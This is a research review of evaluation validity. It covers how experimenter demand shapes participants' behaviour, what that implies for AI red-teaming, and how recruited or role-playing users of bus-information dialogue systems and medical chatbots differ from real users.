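Participants may have other motives than helping. A 1972 review by Stephen Weber and Thomas Cook considered four roles that a participant might adopt:

- The good subject tries to confirm what they take to be the hypothesis.
- The faithful subject follows the instructions and does not act on suspicions.
- The apprehensive subject wants to look good to someone who may be judging them.
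- The negativistic subject tries to spoil the result.

As evidence for the good subject, Orne could cite an early study of his in which the predicted effect appeared only in people who could state the hypothesis. But he recognized that people may work out the hypothesis from what they have just done. The evidence for the faithful subject includes a 1966 experiment by Samuel Fillenbaum, in which people he had deceived did no better or worse on a learning task than people he had not deceived. He would also have found no difference if the deception had made nobody suspicious.

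The apprehensive subject helps explain a puzzling finding about lie detectors. In 1952 Ellson and colleagues reported that people who believed the machine had caught them became harder to catch the next time. Police interrogators assumed the opposite and made a point of showing suspects that the machine worked. When Orne and Lawrence Gustafson interviewed students, they found that many wanted to be caught because they believed only habitual liars could beat the machine.

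Gustafson and Orne then told one group that psychopaths and habitual liars could beat the machine, and told another that highly intelligent, mature people could. This made the first group want to be caught and the second want to escape. Each participant hid the number on a card while the machine recorded the skin's electrical responses. The experimenter then told half of each group, chosen at random, that the machine had found their number. On the next card, people in both groups who had got the result they wanted gave smaller responses and were harder to detect. People who had hoped to escape and failed gave larger responses, as the interrogators would have predicted. Volunteers and suspects wanted opposite results from the same machine, and this was enough to create a conduct gap by reversing the effect of being caught.

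People who act against what a study wants seem to be rare, at least online. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) had the same people make a choice with and without an explicit cue about what the researchers wanted. In a dictator game, where a participant decides how much money to give to another person, 180 of 266 people moved in the direction of the cue and only 7 moved against it. In a task about risk, 146 of 247 moved with the cue and 16 moved against it. The rest did not change their choice.

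Larry Christensen reviewed attempts to validate the four roles and found no conclusive support for any of them. In *Positive Self-Presentation*, he proposed instead that participants mainly want to present themselves well. This fits the students in Sakai's study who did not want to look like conformists, and it could also explain why someone helps one experimenter and resists another. But because this motive can explain both helping and resisting, it is hard to test unless researchers know beforehand what each participant thinks will look good.

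### How large is the effect?

Nobody can directly observe how much participants are already adjusting to hidden cues. The solution that de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth found was to push people openly in both directions. Let a be the average choice that people would make if they didn't care what the researchers wanted. Let a⁺ be the average when the researchers openly ask for a higher choice, and a⁻ the average when they ask for a lower one. If the open cues outweigh any hidden ones, then

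a⁻ ≤ a ≤ a⁺

The same reasoning gives limits for the difference between two conditions, 0 and 1:

a₁⁻ − a₀⁺ ≤ a₁ − a₀ ≤ a₁⁺ − a₀⁻

Random assignment cannot remove the problem, because the treatment itself may hint at what the researchers want. de Quidt and colleagues give the example of a participant who would naturally give away $4 of $10, whether or not the recipient knew that someone was making a choice. When the recipient knows, the participant suspects that the researchers want generosity and gives $5. When the recipient doesn't know, the participant suspects that they want selfishness and gives nothing. The researchers would then measure an effect of $5, though the true effect is zero.

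The method fails if the hidden cue is stronger than the open one. In the economists' model, a participant's belief about what the researchers want runs from −1 (a low choice) to +1 (a high choice). If a hidden cue of strength p points to a high choice and an open cue of strength q points to a low one, the belief is (p − q)/(1 − pq). With p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, this is about −0.24, so the open cue reverses the participant's belief and the lower limit holds. With p = 0.8 and the same q, it is +0.5, so the participant still thinks the researchers want a high choice, and both supposed limits lie above a.

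De Quidt and colleagues applied the method to eleven standard economic tasks, in seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants. For the weak cues, they told participants what they expected, for example "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will invest more". The gap between the upward and downward versions averaged 0.13 standard deviations. It was close to zero when people did a tedious task for no extra pay, and 0.29 when they decided how much money to return to someone who had trusted them with it. For the strong cues, the researchers asked for a favour, for example "You will do us a favor if you give more". The gap then averaged 0.6 standard deviations and ranged from 0.23 to 1.06. Each gap is the difference between two opposite pushes, so a single push would typically move people by less.

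Orne suspected that cues become less effective, or even backfire, when they are too obvious. In these experiments, the more blatant wording shifted people's responses over four times as far as the weaker wording did. This shows that an open request can have a large effect, but it doesn't refute Orne, because he was thinking of cues that people barely notice, and even the weak cues here were explicit.

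Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, found much smaller effects. They repeated five political science experiments in online surveys with over 12,000 people. In one, participants chose between news articles from outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC, and the hypothesis was that they would prefer an outlet friendly to their own party. Some participants learned nothing about the hypothesis, some got a hint and some read it in full. Other versions gave people opposite hypotheses, or offered a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the stated one. Knowing the hypothesis did not make the results more favourable to it. The bonus sometimes did, but Mummolo and Peterson detected no effect when they pooled all the experiments.

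Gaurav Sood's explanation, discussed in the blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), is that many participants never took in the information. Mummolo and Peterson's own checks partly support him. Without help, 33% of participants picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. In the first two experiments, stating it outright raised that share by only 14 and 19 percentage points. If the statement informed an extra 19% of people and each of them shifted by half a standard deviation, the average would move by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which is easy to miss. The people who guessed correctly without help may also have been adjusting their answers already, in which case there were demand effects in the uninformed group too.

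Inattention is probably not the whole explanation. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) gave 2,254 participants a dictator game, a moral dilemma or an exercise meant to change attitudes towards a group, and told some of them the hypothesis. This changed what participants believed the study was about, but the researchers found no evidence that it changed their behaviour, judgments or attitudes.

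The two larger projects also measured different things. De Quidt and colleagues' main figures show how far a cue moves the level of a choice, while Mummolo and Peterson measured whether a cue changes the difference between two groups. A cue that raises both groups' answers equally can have a large effect on the first measure and none on the second. A difference is also harder for participants to distort. Someone asked to give more money only has to give more, but someone who sees one version of a news story has to guess what the other version was like and which answer would help the researchers.

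Coles and colleagues pooled 252 effects from 52 studies in *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*. On average, telling people what a study expected moved their responses towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). The effects varied so much that this average is a poor guide to any one study. A new effect would probably fall between −0.46, a moderate shift against the hypothesis, and 0.89, a large shift towards it. If the underlying effects are normally distributed with the spread that Coles and colleagues estimated, about a quarter of them go against the hypothesis.

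Economists tend to find these results reassuring. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects* that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. But much of good design consists of hiding what the researchers hope to see, and red-team organisers have to tell people to look for failures.

### From experiments to red teams

None of these experiments involved people attacking an AI system, so applying their results to red teaming requires inference. Red teaming's explicit goal is the feature most likely to produce a large effect. An instruction to make a chatbot behave badly is more direct than a request for a favour. Red-teamers can also usually see which replies would count as success, while participants in the survey experiments had to work much harder to give researchers what they wanted.

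Some of that effect is intentional. De Quidt and colleagues point out that an experimenter sometimes stands in for a real authority, such as an employer, and that the wish to satisfy the experimenter is then part of what the study should measure. Similarly, organisers give red-teamers a hostile goal because real attackers have one. The goal causes error when it leads red-teamers to do things real attackers would not, such as trying a hundred variations of a request because a good red-teamer is thorough.

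Prizes probably push in the same direction. The 25-cent bonus had little overall effect, but it was small and many participants may not have known how to earn it. Orne mentions Robert Rosenthal's finding that experimenters became less biased when paid for "good results", perhaps because the payment made them aware of their own wishes. Prizes seem less likely to have that effect on red-teamers, because their job is to trick the chatbot, while Rosenthal's experimenters had a duty to report honestly.

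The effect of a known observer is harder to predict. Crowdworkers working through a web page have little contact with the organisers, like the online participants who barely responded to information about a hypothesis. Experts who meet the developers and spend days on the work are more like Orne's volunteers. Orne thought people cared more about a study's outcome when they put more time and effort into it. But being watched can also inhibit people. A tester worried about how they look may not want to type a convincing request for child abuse material into a system that records their name.

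Like the students who reached into the acid, red-teamers can assume that the organisers have made the exercise safe. This could make them bolder than real offenders, or less careful to disguise what they want.

Tests of ordinary use, such as NIST's meal and travel tasks, give testers weaker cues. Testers may suspect that the organisers hope the chatbot will do well, but nobody has asked them for a favour. The average shift is therefore likely to be small, although the wide range in the meta-analysis means a particular test could still be quite inaccurate in either direction. Cues could also distort a comparison of two systems if testers know which one is new and supposedly safer, and treat it differently.

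Applying the bounding method to a red team's results would not show how ordinary users behave. Organisers could tell half the team that they expect many failures and the other half that they expect few, but both halves would still know that their job was to attack. The lower limit could still be above the rate the organisers want to estimate, as in the example with p = 0.8. The method is better suited to a narrower question, such as whether testers label more replies as harmful when they think the organisers are hoping for harmful ones.

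## Do callers with an assigned task behave like callers with a real need?

The most direct test of whether role-played users behave like organic users is to give both groups the same system. Researchers can rarely do this because it requires a system that the public already uses. Even *Real user evaluation of spoken dialogue systems using Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Jurčíček, Keizer and colleagues, 2011) compared crowdworkers with locally recruited testers, so agreement between the two groups would not show that either behaves like people with a real need.

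One exception was Let's Go, an automated telephone service for Pittsburgh bus times built at Carnegie Mellon University. From March 2005 it answered the transport authority's information line at night and at weekends, when no human operators were on duty. Eskenazi, Black and colleagues later offered it to other researchers for experiments, in *Let's Go Lab*, because real users were so hard to get. The system is too old for its error rates to be a guide to current voice assistants, but it is still useful for comparing recruited callers with real ones.

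A caller had to give a departure stop, a destination and a time, and could add a route number. The system repeated each answer ("Leaving from Fifth and Bigelow. Did I get that right?") before looking up a bus.

### Two sets of callers

Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007) surveyed 15 earlier experiments so that the laboratory test in *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* would be typical. Most of the experiments recruited students or colleagues, only one looked for likely users of the system, and all but one gave people a fixed set of tasks.

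Researchers brought 39 people from the University of Pittsburgh into a laboratory and had each of them phone Let's Go for bus information about three trips, such as getting from the university to downtown before 7 p.m. The instructions used maps and pictures so that callers had to choose their own words. The researchers paid them for their time, with no bonus for finding a bus. They compared 102 of these calls with 200 calls that the public made over four days.

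The recruited callers used more words per turn, took more turns and spoke faster than real callers. Real callers interrupted the system more, asked for help more and more often pressed keys instead of speaking. Recruited callers completed 80.7% of their tasks, compared with 67% for real callers. The true gap could plausibly be from about 4 to 24 points, and the range is a little wider because each recruit made several calls. The recruits did better even though one of their three assigned trips required a change of bus, which Let's Go did not explicitly support.

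These rates count calls in which the system gave an answer, whether or not it was right. Raux, Bohus and colleagues (2006), in *Doing Research on a Deployed Spoken Dialogue System*, hand-checked some earlier calls from the public and found that 79% of the "complete" ones had succeeded. If the same share held for both groups here, the success rates would be about 64% and 53%. The share may have differed between the groups, because a regular passenger is more likely than someone following a map to notice that the system has named the wrong stop.

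Some of the interruptions may not have been real. Let's Go was designed to stop talking when it detected speech, but in 52% of the 102 calls that Raux and colleagues labelled, it wrongly stopped because of a noise or a murmur of agreement. Real callers also phoned from noisier places. Ai and colleagues listened to the start of the calls and heard only background noise in 20% of real callers' turns, compared with 2% of recruited callers' turns. They counted interruptions automatically, so noise from a television, for example, could have raised the count.

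Ai and colleagues concluded that the two sets of calls had a similar structure, but the evidence for this is thin. They sorted what the callers and the system did into seven kinds of act, such as asking for information or confirming it, and reported significant differences in four. The other three may have matched because the system controlled the conversation and asked every caller for the same few facts in much the same way.

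The opening requests differed more clearly. Let's Go began by asking "What can I do for you?" Most real callers answered with a route number, and many already knew their bus and only wanted to know when it was coming. Recruited callers often began with a departure place or a destination, which is what their maps showed. Much of this difference is a mix gap, since none of the assigned tasks was to check the times of a familiar bus. Reweighting the results therefore could not have shown how well the system handled such calls.

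The differences also mattered for design. Callers who interrupt often need short help messages, while recruited callers might have listened to longer ones. The Let's Go team had already learned this from the public, who kept interrupting an opening apology and missing the advice that followed. After the team shortened its messages and changed some of its other responses to misunderstandings, the share of these responses that led to a correctly understood reply rose from 19.8% to 24.1%.

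Turunen, Hakulinen and Kainulainen (2006), in *Evaluation of a spoken dialogue system with usability tests*, compared usability tests of another bus timetable service with 30 months of real calls. They too found highly significant differences in interruptions and help requests, as well as in silences and requests to repeat. Explicit requests to quit were also far more common in one group than the other, at 65% against 3%. Presumably test participants told the system when they had finished, while real callers just hung up. Real calls from the service's early days also differed from later ones, so a test with only first-time callers may represent a service's launch better than its second year.

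### How the best system lost its lead

The Spoken Dialog Challenge of 2010 is evidence that tests with recruited callers overstate some systems' performance more than others'. Four teams entered systems for Pittsburgh's bus information phone line. In a control test, speech researchers from the participating sites phoned each system twice to carry out scenarios shown on a web page. The organisers then connected the three most stable systems to real callers in July and August, for two days at a time.

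*Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* (Black, Burger and colleagues, 2011) reports how often each system gave a correct answer, judged by hand. A correct statement that there was no bus also counted. The table includes the word error rate, which is the number of words the speech recogniser got wrong, missed or added, as a percentage of the words spoken.

| System | Completed, control test | Completed, real callers | Word error rate, control test | Word error rate, real callers |
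|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9% | 60.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| 3 | 89.4% | 64.6% | 27.9% | 42.5% |
| 4 | 74.6% | 71.9% | 27.5% | 35.7% |

System 3 won the control test by almost 15 points but finished 7 points behind system 4 with real callers, so anyone who had used the control test to choose a system for the public would have chosen the wrong one. Each difference is about two and a half times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either. Completion also fell for systems 1 and 4, but by so little that chance could explain it.

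Speech recognition explains much of the change. Systems 3 and 4 had about the same error rate with the researchers, but with real callers the rate rose by 14.6 points for system 3 and only 8.2 for system 4. *Effects of Word Error Rate in the DARPA Communicator Data* (Sanders, Le and Garofolo, 2002) found that in travel-planning systems, 10 extra points of word error were associated with a drop in task completion of about 9 points in one year's data and 7 in the next. At those rates, the extra errors would have lowered system 3's completion rate by 10 to 13 points, or about half of its total drop. The effect may have been larger for calls about bus times.

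Black and colleagues thought that system 4 coped better because it asked for one piece of information at a time, while system 3 gave callers more freedom. The researchers in the control test may have depended less on this guidance. An experiment on the live Let's Go service supports part of this explanation. Raux and colleagues tried different opening questions on about 1,000 calls each. The system failed to understand 53% of first replies to "What can I do for you?", compared with 32% when it asked for a bus number or departure place. But completion rates were nearly the same, perhaps because the system switched to the narrower question after two failures.

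Calls also failed in different ways in the control test than with real callers, which the overall rates don't show. A failed call could end with no information, a false statement that no bus was available, or the wrong times. The next table, calculated from Black and colleagues' published figures, gives each type of failure as a share of calls in each group.

| System | No information | Wrongly told no bus | Wrong times |
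|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% → 18.5% | 5.5% → 13.9% | 26.3% → 7.3% |
| 3 | 1.3% → 14.0% | 0% → 17.9% | 9.3% → 3.5% |
| 4 | 9.6% → 11.0% | 0% → 11.0% | 15.7% → 6.0% |

In 158 control calls, systems 3 and 4 never wrongly told a caller that there was no bus. When the public called, this was system 3's most common failure. The control test therefore missed a common kind of failure and also ranked the systems wrongly. System 4's completion rate was nearly the same with the public only because it gave wrong times less often and wrongly said there was no bus more often.

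Scoring may explain part of the drop in wrong times. The control callers had written scenarios to score against, but nobody could be sure what a real caller wanted. Pittsburgh residents may also have caught mistakes about local stops that a researcher abroad would have accepted.

### Were the recruited callers more patient?

Ai and colleagues thought that recruited callers were more patient and tried harder, and Black and colleagues raised the same possibility. In both comparisons, recruited callers stayed on the line longer. Their calls to system 4, for example, lasted 154 seconds on average, compared with 126 for real callers. Someone who has set aside an hour for a study is probably more willing to repeat a street name for the fourth time than a passenger standing in the rain.

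But call length is a poor measure of patience. A call that ends in an answer usually takes longer than one the caller abandons, so the group whose speech the system recognises more accurately will tend to have longer calls even if both groups are equally patient. Black and colleagues acknowledged that real callers may have given up because the system made more errors in recognising their speech.

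Real callers also had reasons to hang up other than impatience. Raux, Langner and colleagues (2005) mention in *Let's Go Public!* that a caller's bus might arrive. Other callers who were having trouble hung up and phoned straight back, so one attempt became two calls, the first of them a failure. The team heard reactions ranging from amusement and sarcasm to "infinite patience".

Background noise is a strong alternative explanation for the differences between recruited and real callers. Let's Go had a word error rate of 68% with the public, while the same recogniser had error rates of 17% for native speakers and 43% for non-native speakers in more controlled conditions. Members of the public called from the street, or with loud televisions and crying babies in the background, whereas Ai and colleagues' recruits used a landline in a laboratory. Good acting would not have reproduced the public's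 calling conditions, but a study could reproduce some of them by having recruits call from a bus stop.

The control callers in the 2010 challenge also differed from the public in being speech researchers, who knew how to talk to a machine. But most did not know Pittsburgh, so they had to use unfamiliar place names and could not easily tell when an answer was wrong. These two differences probably had opposite effects, and the results don't show how large either effect was. To measure the difference in patience alone, researchers would have to compare how many callers in each group hang up after the same number of failures, on equally clear lines.

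A 2001 evaluation in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, came closer to isolating the effect of a real need. *DARPA Communicator*, by Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues, reports that NIST recruited people who made at least six trips a year to call eight travel-planning systems. All of them planned real trips of their own, and some also planned assigned trips. Calls about real trips and simple assigned round trips took similar amounts of time and left callers similarly satisfied. Calls about assigned trips with several legs took longer and left callers less satisfied, but few of the real trips were that complicated.

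When both groups were made up of the same kind of people, a real need made little difference to average duration or satisfaction. This is some evidence that noise, local knowledge and the choice of tasks caused much of the gap in Pittsburgh. The evidence is limited because the callers with real trips were still in a study. They filled in a questionnaire after every call and earned a bonus for completing an itinerary. The groups could also have differed in how often they interrupted or how they phrased their requests without this affecting average duration or satisfaction.

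How a study presents a task can change those details. In the programme's 2000 evaluation, callers read their assigned trips from a table and recited the entries, producing stilted answers such as "Wednesday, October 11th, 2000". In 2001 the organisers played recorded descriptions instead, so that callers would remember the trip but not the wording.

*DARPA Communicator Evaluation* (Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues, 2002) explains that the organisers introduced the bonus because of concerns that callers in 2000 had not seriously tried to complete their tasks. The complaint about the Pittsburgh recruits was the opposite, that they seemed to try harder than real passengers even without a bonus. Recruited callers evidently differ in how patient they are with an assigned task, and how hard they try may depend on what the study pays them for.

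## Do people playing patients use medical chatbots as real patients do?

Medical schools have long hired actors to play patients. In the usual method, which Fajardo V., Proniakin and colleagues (2026) describe in *MEDPI*, teachers write a detailed case, a trained actor (a "standardised patient") performs it in an interview with a student, and an examiner scores the student against fixed criteria.

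Researchers validated standardised patients, who are actors trained to play patients, as a way to measure doctors. In 2000 John Peabody and colleagues used them as the gold standard for judging two cheaper measures, written cases and medical records, and found that doctors' answers to the written cases came closer to the standard. Other researchers have sent actors to clinics unannounced to see whether doctors would notice. An actor can help measure doctors and go unnoticed without behaving as a sick person would. Examiners also want every student to meet the same patient, so they train actors to give consistent answers, whereas real patients with the same illness may describe it differently.

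Actors have become a standard for judging artificial patients. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares language models playing patients with human actors in interviews about respiratory illness. Most of the models followed the clinician's wording more closely than the actors did, and the models used a more varied vocabulary and fewer hesitations. A model that corrected these differences would sound like an actor, but not necessarily like a real patient.

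### Ten scenarios and three chatbots

The best-known test of medical chatbots with members of the public also relied on role-play. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults online and paid them £2.25 each. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and each participant worked through up to two.

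One scenario begins "You are playing the part of a 20-year-old male patient" and describes a sudden, severe headache during an evening at the cinema. The scenarios also contained details irrelevant to the illness, so participants had to decide what was worth mentioning. Participants then chose the health service they needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had led them to that choice. Their list of conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from a list that four other doctors had drawn up.

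Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a website they trusted, such as the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the chatbots the full scenarios, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right service in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right service about as often as the chatbot users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

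All three chatbots date from 2024, and newer models are much more capable. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance, but say it is unclear whether better medical knowledge would help real users.

### Where the information was lost

The chatbots did worse in conversation than when they had the whole scenario in front of them.

| Chatbot | Named a relevant condition when given the scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
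|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The average fell from 94.9% to 68.6%. Command R+ scored lowest of the three on its own and highest in conversation, but the margins of error overlap, so the reversal could be due to chance.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never added any more symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two people with the brain-bleed scenario described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

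Some of the loss may come from how participants asked. The researchers had asked the chatbots outright for relevant conditions, while several participants asked narrower questions such as "Could this be related to stress?"

A larger drop, of at least 34 percentage points, came after the chatbot had answered. Chatbots named a relevant condition in 68.6% of conversations, but at most 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they picked out the correct suggestions only slightly better than chance.

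Role-play could have contributed to both losses. A sick person can describe their symptoms without consulting a script. One participant withheld some symptoms and later used them to check the chatbot's suggestions, which is less risky for someone who isn't ill. Participants also had little reason to study a long reply or list every condition it mentioned, because nothing depended on their answer.

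The choice of a health service was even further from real life. Participants played the patient during the chat, but at the end they only said what they would do. Both sides of the dispute in psychology distrusted this kind of role-playing. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the scenarios were. Pain or fear might have made real patients more cautious, but real patients also have reasons to delay, such as embarrassment or losing a day's pay.

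### A language model in the patient's place

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o as the patient. They told it that it had no medical knowledge and should use everyday language, keep its messages short and not invent symptoms. GPT-4o read a scenario, consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions. They ran each of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot ten times.

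The simulated patients outperformed the human participants, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and choosing the right service in 57.3%. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten runs chose the right service or none did.

The researchers also checked whether the scenarios that were hard for simulated patients were hard for people. They found no relationship for naming conditions. The regression slopes for the three chatbots were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, where a slope of 1 would mean that human accuracy rose point for point with simulated accuracy. For choosing a service, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20. With a slope of 0.33, people would do 33 percentage points better on a scenario where simulated patients were always right than on one where they were always wrong, which is enough to be useful. But each slope is based on only ten scenarios,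 and the margins of error range from ±0.25 to ±0.51. The results rule out a close match between simulated and human patients but not a moderate relationship. They also cover only one model simulating patients, with one prompt.

### Everyone in the study was acting

Many accounts of this experiment describe it as comparing simulated patients with real ones. BMJ Future Health (2026) contrasts "AI simulated patients" with "real people", which is accurate but easy to misread. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* refers to a drop in performance "between the lab and real-world conditions". The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, describes patients who were less likely to get the right diagnosis than patients who googled their symptoms. Even Bean and colleagues call their participants "patients using LLMs" at one point. *Medical chatbots* (2026), a post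 on the statistics blog StatsChat, more precisely calls the participants "people pretending to be patients".

The experiment compared members of the public playing patients with GPT-4o playing patients. The gap of at least 26 points between them on naming conditions is good evidence that GPT-4o, with that prompt, played the part differently. The people probably behaved more like real patients, but the experiment had no group of real patients to compare them with.

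Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their written scenarios, which they used to limit the risk to participants, left out the "feelings of urgency and stress" that come with life-threatening symptoms. They recommend moving to more realistic tests once chatbots succeed in scenarios. This order makes sense if scenarios are easier for chatbots than real use. But if people try less hard when they are acting, a chatbot could fail the scenarios and still be useful to patients.

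*How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), a study of chatbots' bedside manner, also gave online participants simulated scenarios and has a similar caveat about low stakes and weaker emotions. It adds that the wish to be a "good patient" or to be liked matters less with a chatbot than with a doctor. An actor trained for interviews with doctors may therefore be more polite to a chatbot than its ordinary users are.

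The comparison between chatbot users and the control group is more trustworthy than the percentages, because participants in both groups were acting and had been assigned at random. But a lack of effort may worsen results more in a conversation, where the user has to supply the facts, than on a web page that lists the symptoms to look for. The evidence comes from healthy people acting out ten scenarios, and the chatbot users chose the right service as often as the control group did, so the conclusion on the Oxford Internet Institute's project page that "people are better off not using chatbots" is too strong.

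### Who types in the symptoms, and who wrote them?

Researchers had encountered similar problems with symptom checkers, apps that ask about symptoms and suggest a cause or level of urgency. They usually test these apps with vignettes, short written cases that a few testers enter as if they were the patient.

The choice of tester can change the result considerably. In *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers* (Meczner, 2024), laypeople entered 114 vignettes into an app made by Healthily, which employed the researchers and funded the work. Three testers who were free to interpret the vignettes all chose the same main complaint, judged by its medical meaning, in only 21 of them. When the same people repeated the task about six months later, they matched their earlier choices in 32.5% to 57% of cases.

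Three other testers received the main complaints ready-made, along with strict instructions on how to answer the app's questions. Even then, the app's accuracy ranged from 43.9% with one tester to 57% with another, and all three testers entered the case exactly as written in only 35 of the 114 vignettes. Some errors were unavoidable because a vignette can't cover every question the app might ask. In one case, the app required testers to say whether a cough was dry, which a real patient would have known but the vignette didn't specify.

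Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating self-triage accuracy of laypeople, symptom-assessment apps, and large language models*, examined the other problem, that clinicians usually write the vignettes. Following Brunswik's advice to sample situations from the setting of interest, they collected two weeks of posts from a Reddit forum where people describe their symptoms to doctors. They drew 45 posts at random, with quotas to match the kinds of symptom people enter into symptom checkers, and changed little beyond typing errors and units. They compared results on these posts with results on 45 vignettes that clinicians wrote for a 2015 study. Laypeople, apps and language models had to decide whether the person in each case needed emergency care, non-emergency care or only self-care.

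The first two columns of figures in the table give the share of correct decisions. Apps and language models scored much higher on the real posts, but the two sets contained different mixes of cases, so these scores are not directly comparable. The published accuracy rates imply that the clinicians' set was split equally between the three levels of urgency, while the real posts included 2 emergencies, 30 non-emergencies and 13 self-care cases. The last column shows what each group would have scored on the clinicians' vignettes if that set had had the same mix of cases as the real posts.

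| Who decided | Clinicians' vignettes | Real posts | Clinicians' vignettes, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 60.9% | 62.4% | 62.1% |
| Symptom checkers | 48.9% | 67.8% | 52.0% |
| Language models | 57.8% | 67.6% | 67.0% |

The mix of cases explains almost all of the difference for the language models. They told nearly everyone to see a doctor, which scores well when most of the cases call for one. The mix explains only 3 of the 19 points for the symptom checkers. Patients' own wording may explain some of the rest, but the older app results came from an earlier study, and Kopka and colleagues counted an app as correct if either of the two students entering the cases got the right answer.

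Kopka and colleagues also suggest that laypeople recognise emergencies better than earlier work implied, because their participants identified 78.6% of the emergencies in the real posts and 67.5% in the clinicians' vignettes. This is very weak evidence, since the real posts included only two emergencies. The app that ranked first on the clinicians' vignettes came joint seventh on the real posts.

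Real cases can also be harder to diagnose than written ones. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy* (Fraser, 2023) used data from an earlier study in which patients waiting in an emergency department entered their own symptoms into a symptom checker called Ada. A research assistant copied their answers into two versions of ChatGPT. Among the 30 patients with enough data, the older version's first three suggestions included a diagnosis from the treating doctor in 63% of cases, and the newer version's did in 50%. Three doctors who read the same answers averaged 69%.

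Doctors working from real patients' answers scored well below the 94.9% that chatbots achieved on Bean and colleagues' scenarios, but both the scoring and the cases differed. Bean and colleagues' doctors had revised each scenario until the best course of action was unambiguous, while the real patients' cases had no such editing. A lower score with real patients therefore doesn't by itself show that they communicate worse than role-players.

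### People with symptoms of their own

According to the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026), Moritz Reis, Wilfried Kunde and colleagues asked 500 people, both healthy and sick, to write reports of an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms. They told participants that either a chatbot or a doctor would read the reports. Reports written for a chatbot were less suitable for judging urgency and were shorter, averaging 228.7 characters rather than 255.6. The same effect appeared among participants who had the symptoms at the time.

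Healthy role-players therefore seem to resemble people who are ill in at least one way, since both tell a machine less. Kunde's explanation is that many people expect AI to match them to a standard pattern and miss what is particular to their case. But the experimenters varied the supposed reader, not the writer's health, so the result doesn't show that sick and healthy people wrote equally good reports. The sick participants also knew they were writing for a study and that no treatment depended on what they wrote.

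Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, studied far more people with real symptoms. Through the Fitbit app, 13,917 users discussed their own symptoms with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. They were unpaid, but they were not quite organic users, because they had joined a study and knew that it was not medical care. Breda and colleagues randomly assigned them to five versions of the chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions and were on average about 28% more accurate. This suggests that people with real symptoms, like Bean and colleagues' participants, leave out things that a chatbot needs to know.

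Among the 1,228 participants who reported a diagnosis from a clinician, the chatbot's top five suggestions included that diagnosis in 77.7% of cases. Breda and colleagues contrast work like theirs with the 34.5% in Bean and colleagues' experiment, but that figure measures what participants wrote down afterwards. A closer comparison is with the 66% to 73% of role-played conversations in which the chatbot named a relevant condition. Those rates are fairly close to 77.7%, but the models, illnesses and scoring all differed, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

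Google's research chatbot AMIE is one of the few systems that researchers have tested first with actors and later with patients. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) reports that AMIE diagnosed more accurately than primary care doctors in text chats with patient actors. In Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. For the 98 who then saw a clinician, the final diagnosis was on AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities in 90% of cases and among the first three in 75%. The doctors who supervised the chats never had to stop one. Evaluators who did not know which diagnoses were AMIE's found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's diagnoses and the clinicians', but rated the clinicians' treatment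 plans as more practical and cost-effective.

AMIE thus did better than doctors when the patients were actors and about as well as doctors when the patients were real. Using actors may have inflated AMIE's results, but the studies also differed in other ways. In the actor studies, doctors could only text with the patient, while in the clinic they saw the patient and received a transcript of AMIE's conversation. AMIE also ran on newer models in the clinic.

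The clinic's patients were also a selected group. They needed a computer and had to speak English as their main language, and the researchers excluded anyone with a known pregnancy or a mental health complaint. About half of the participants were under 50, although people over 60 made over half of the clinic's urgent care visits. A doctor watched every chat through screen sharing, which may have made some patients more careful than they would be at home.

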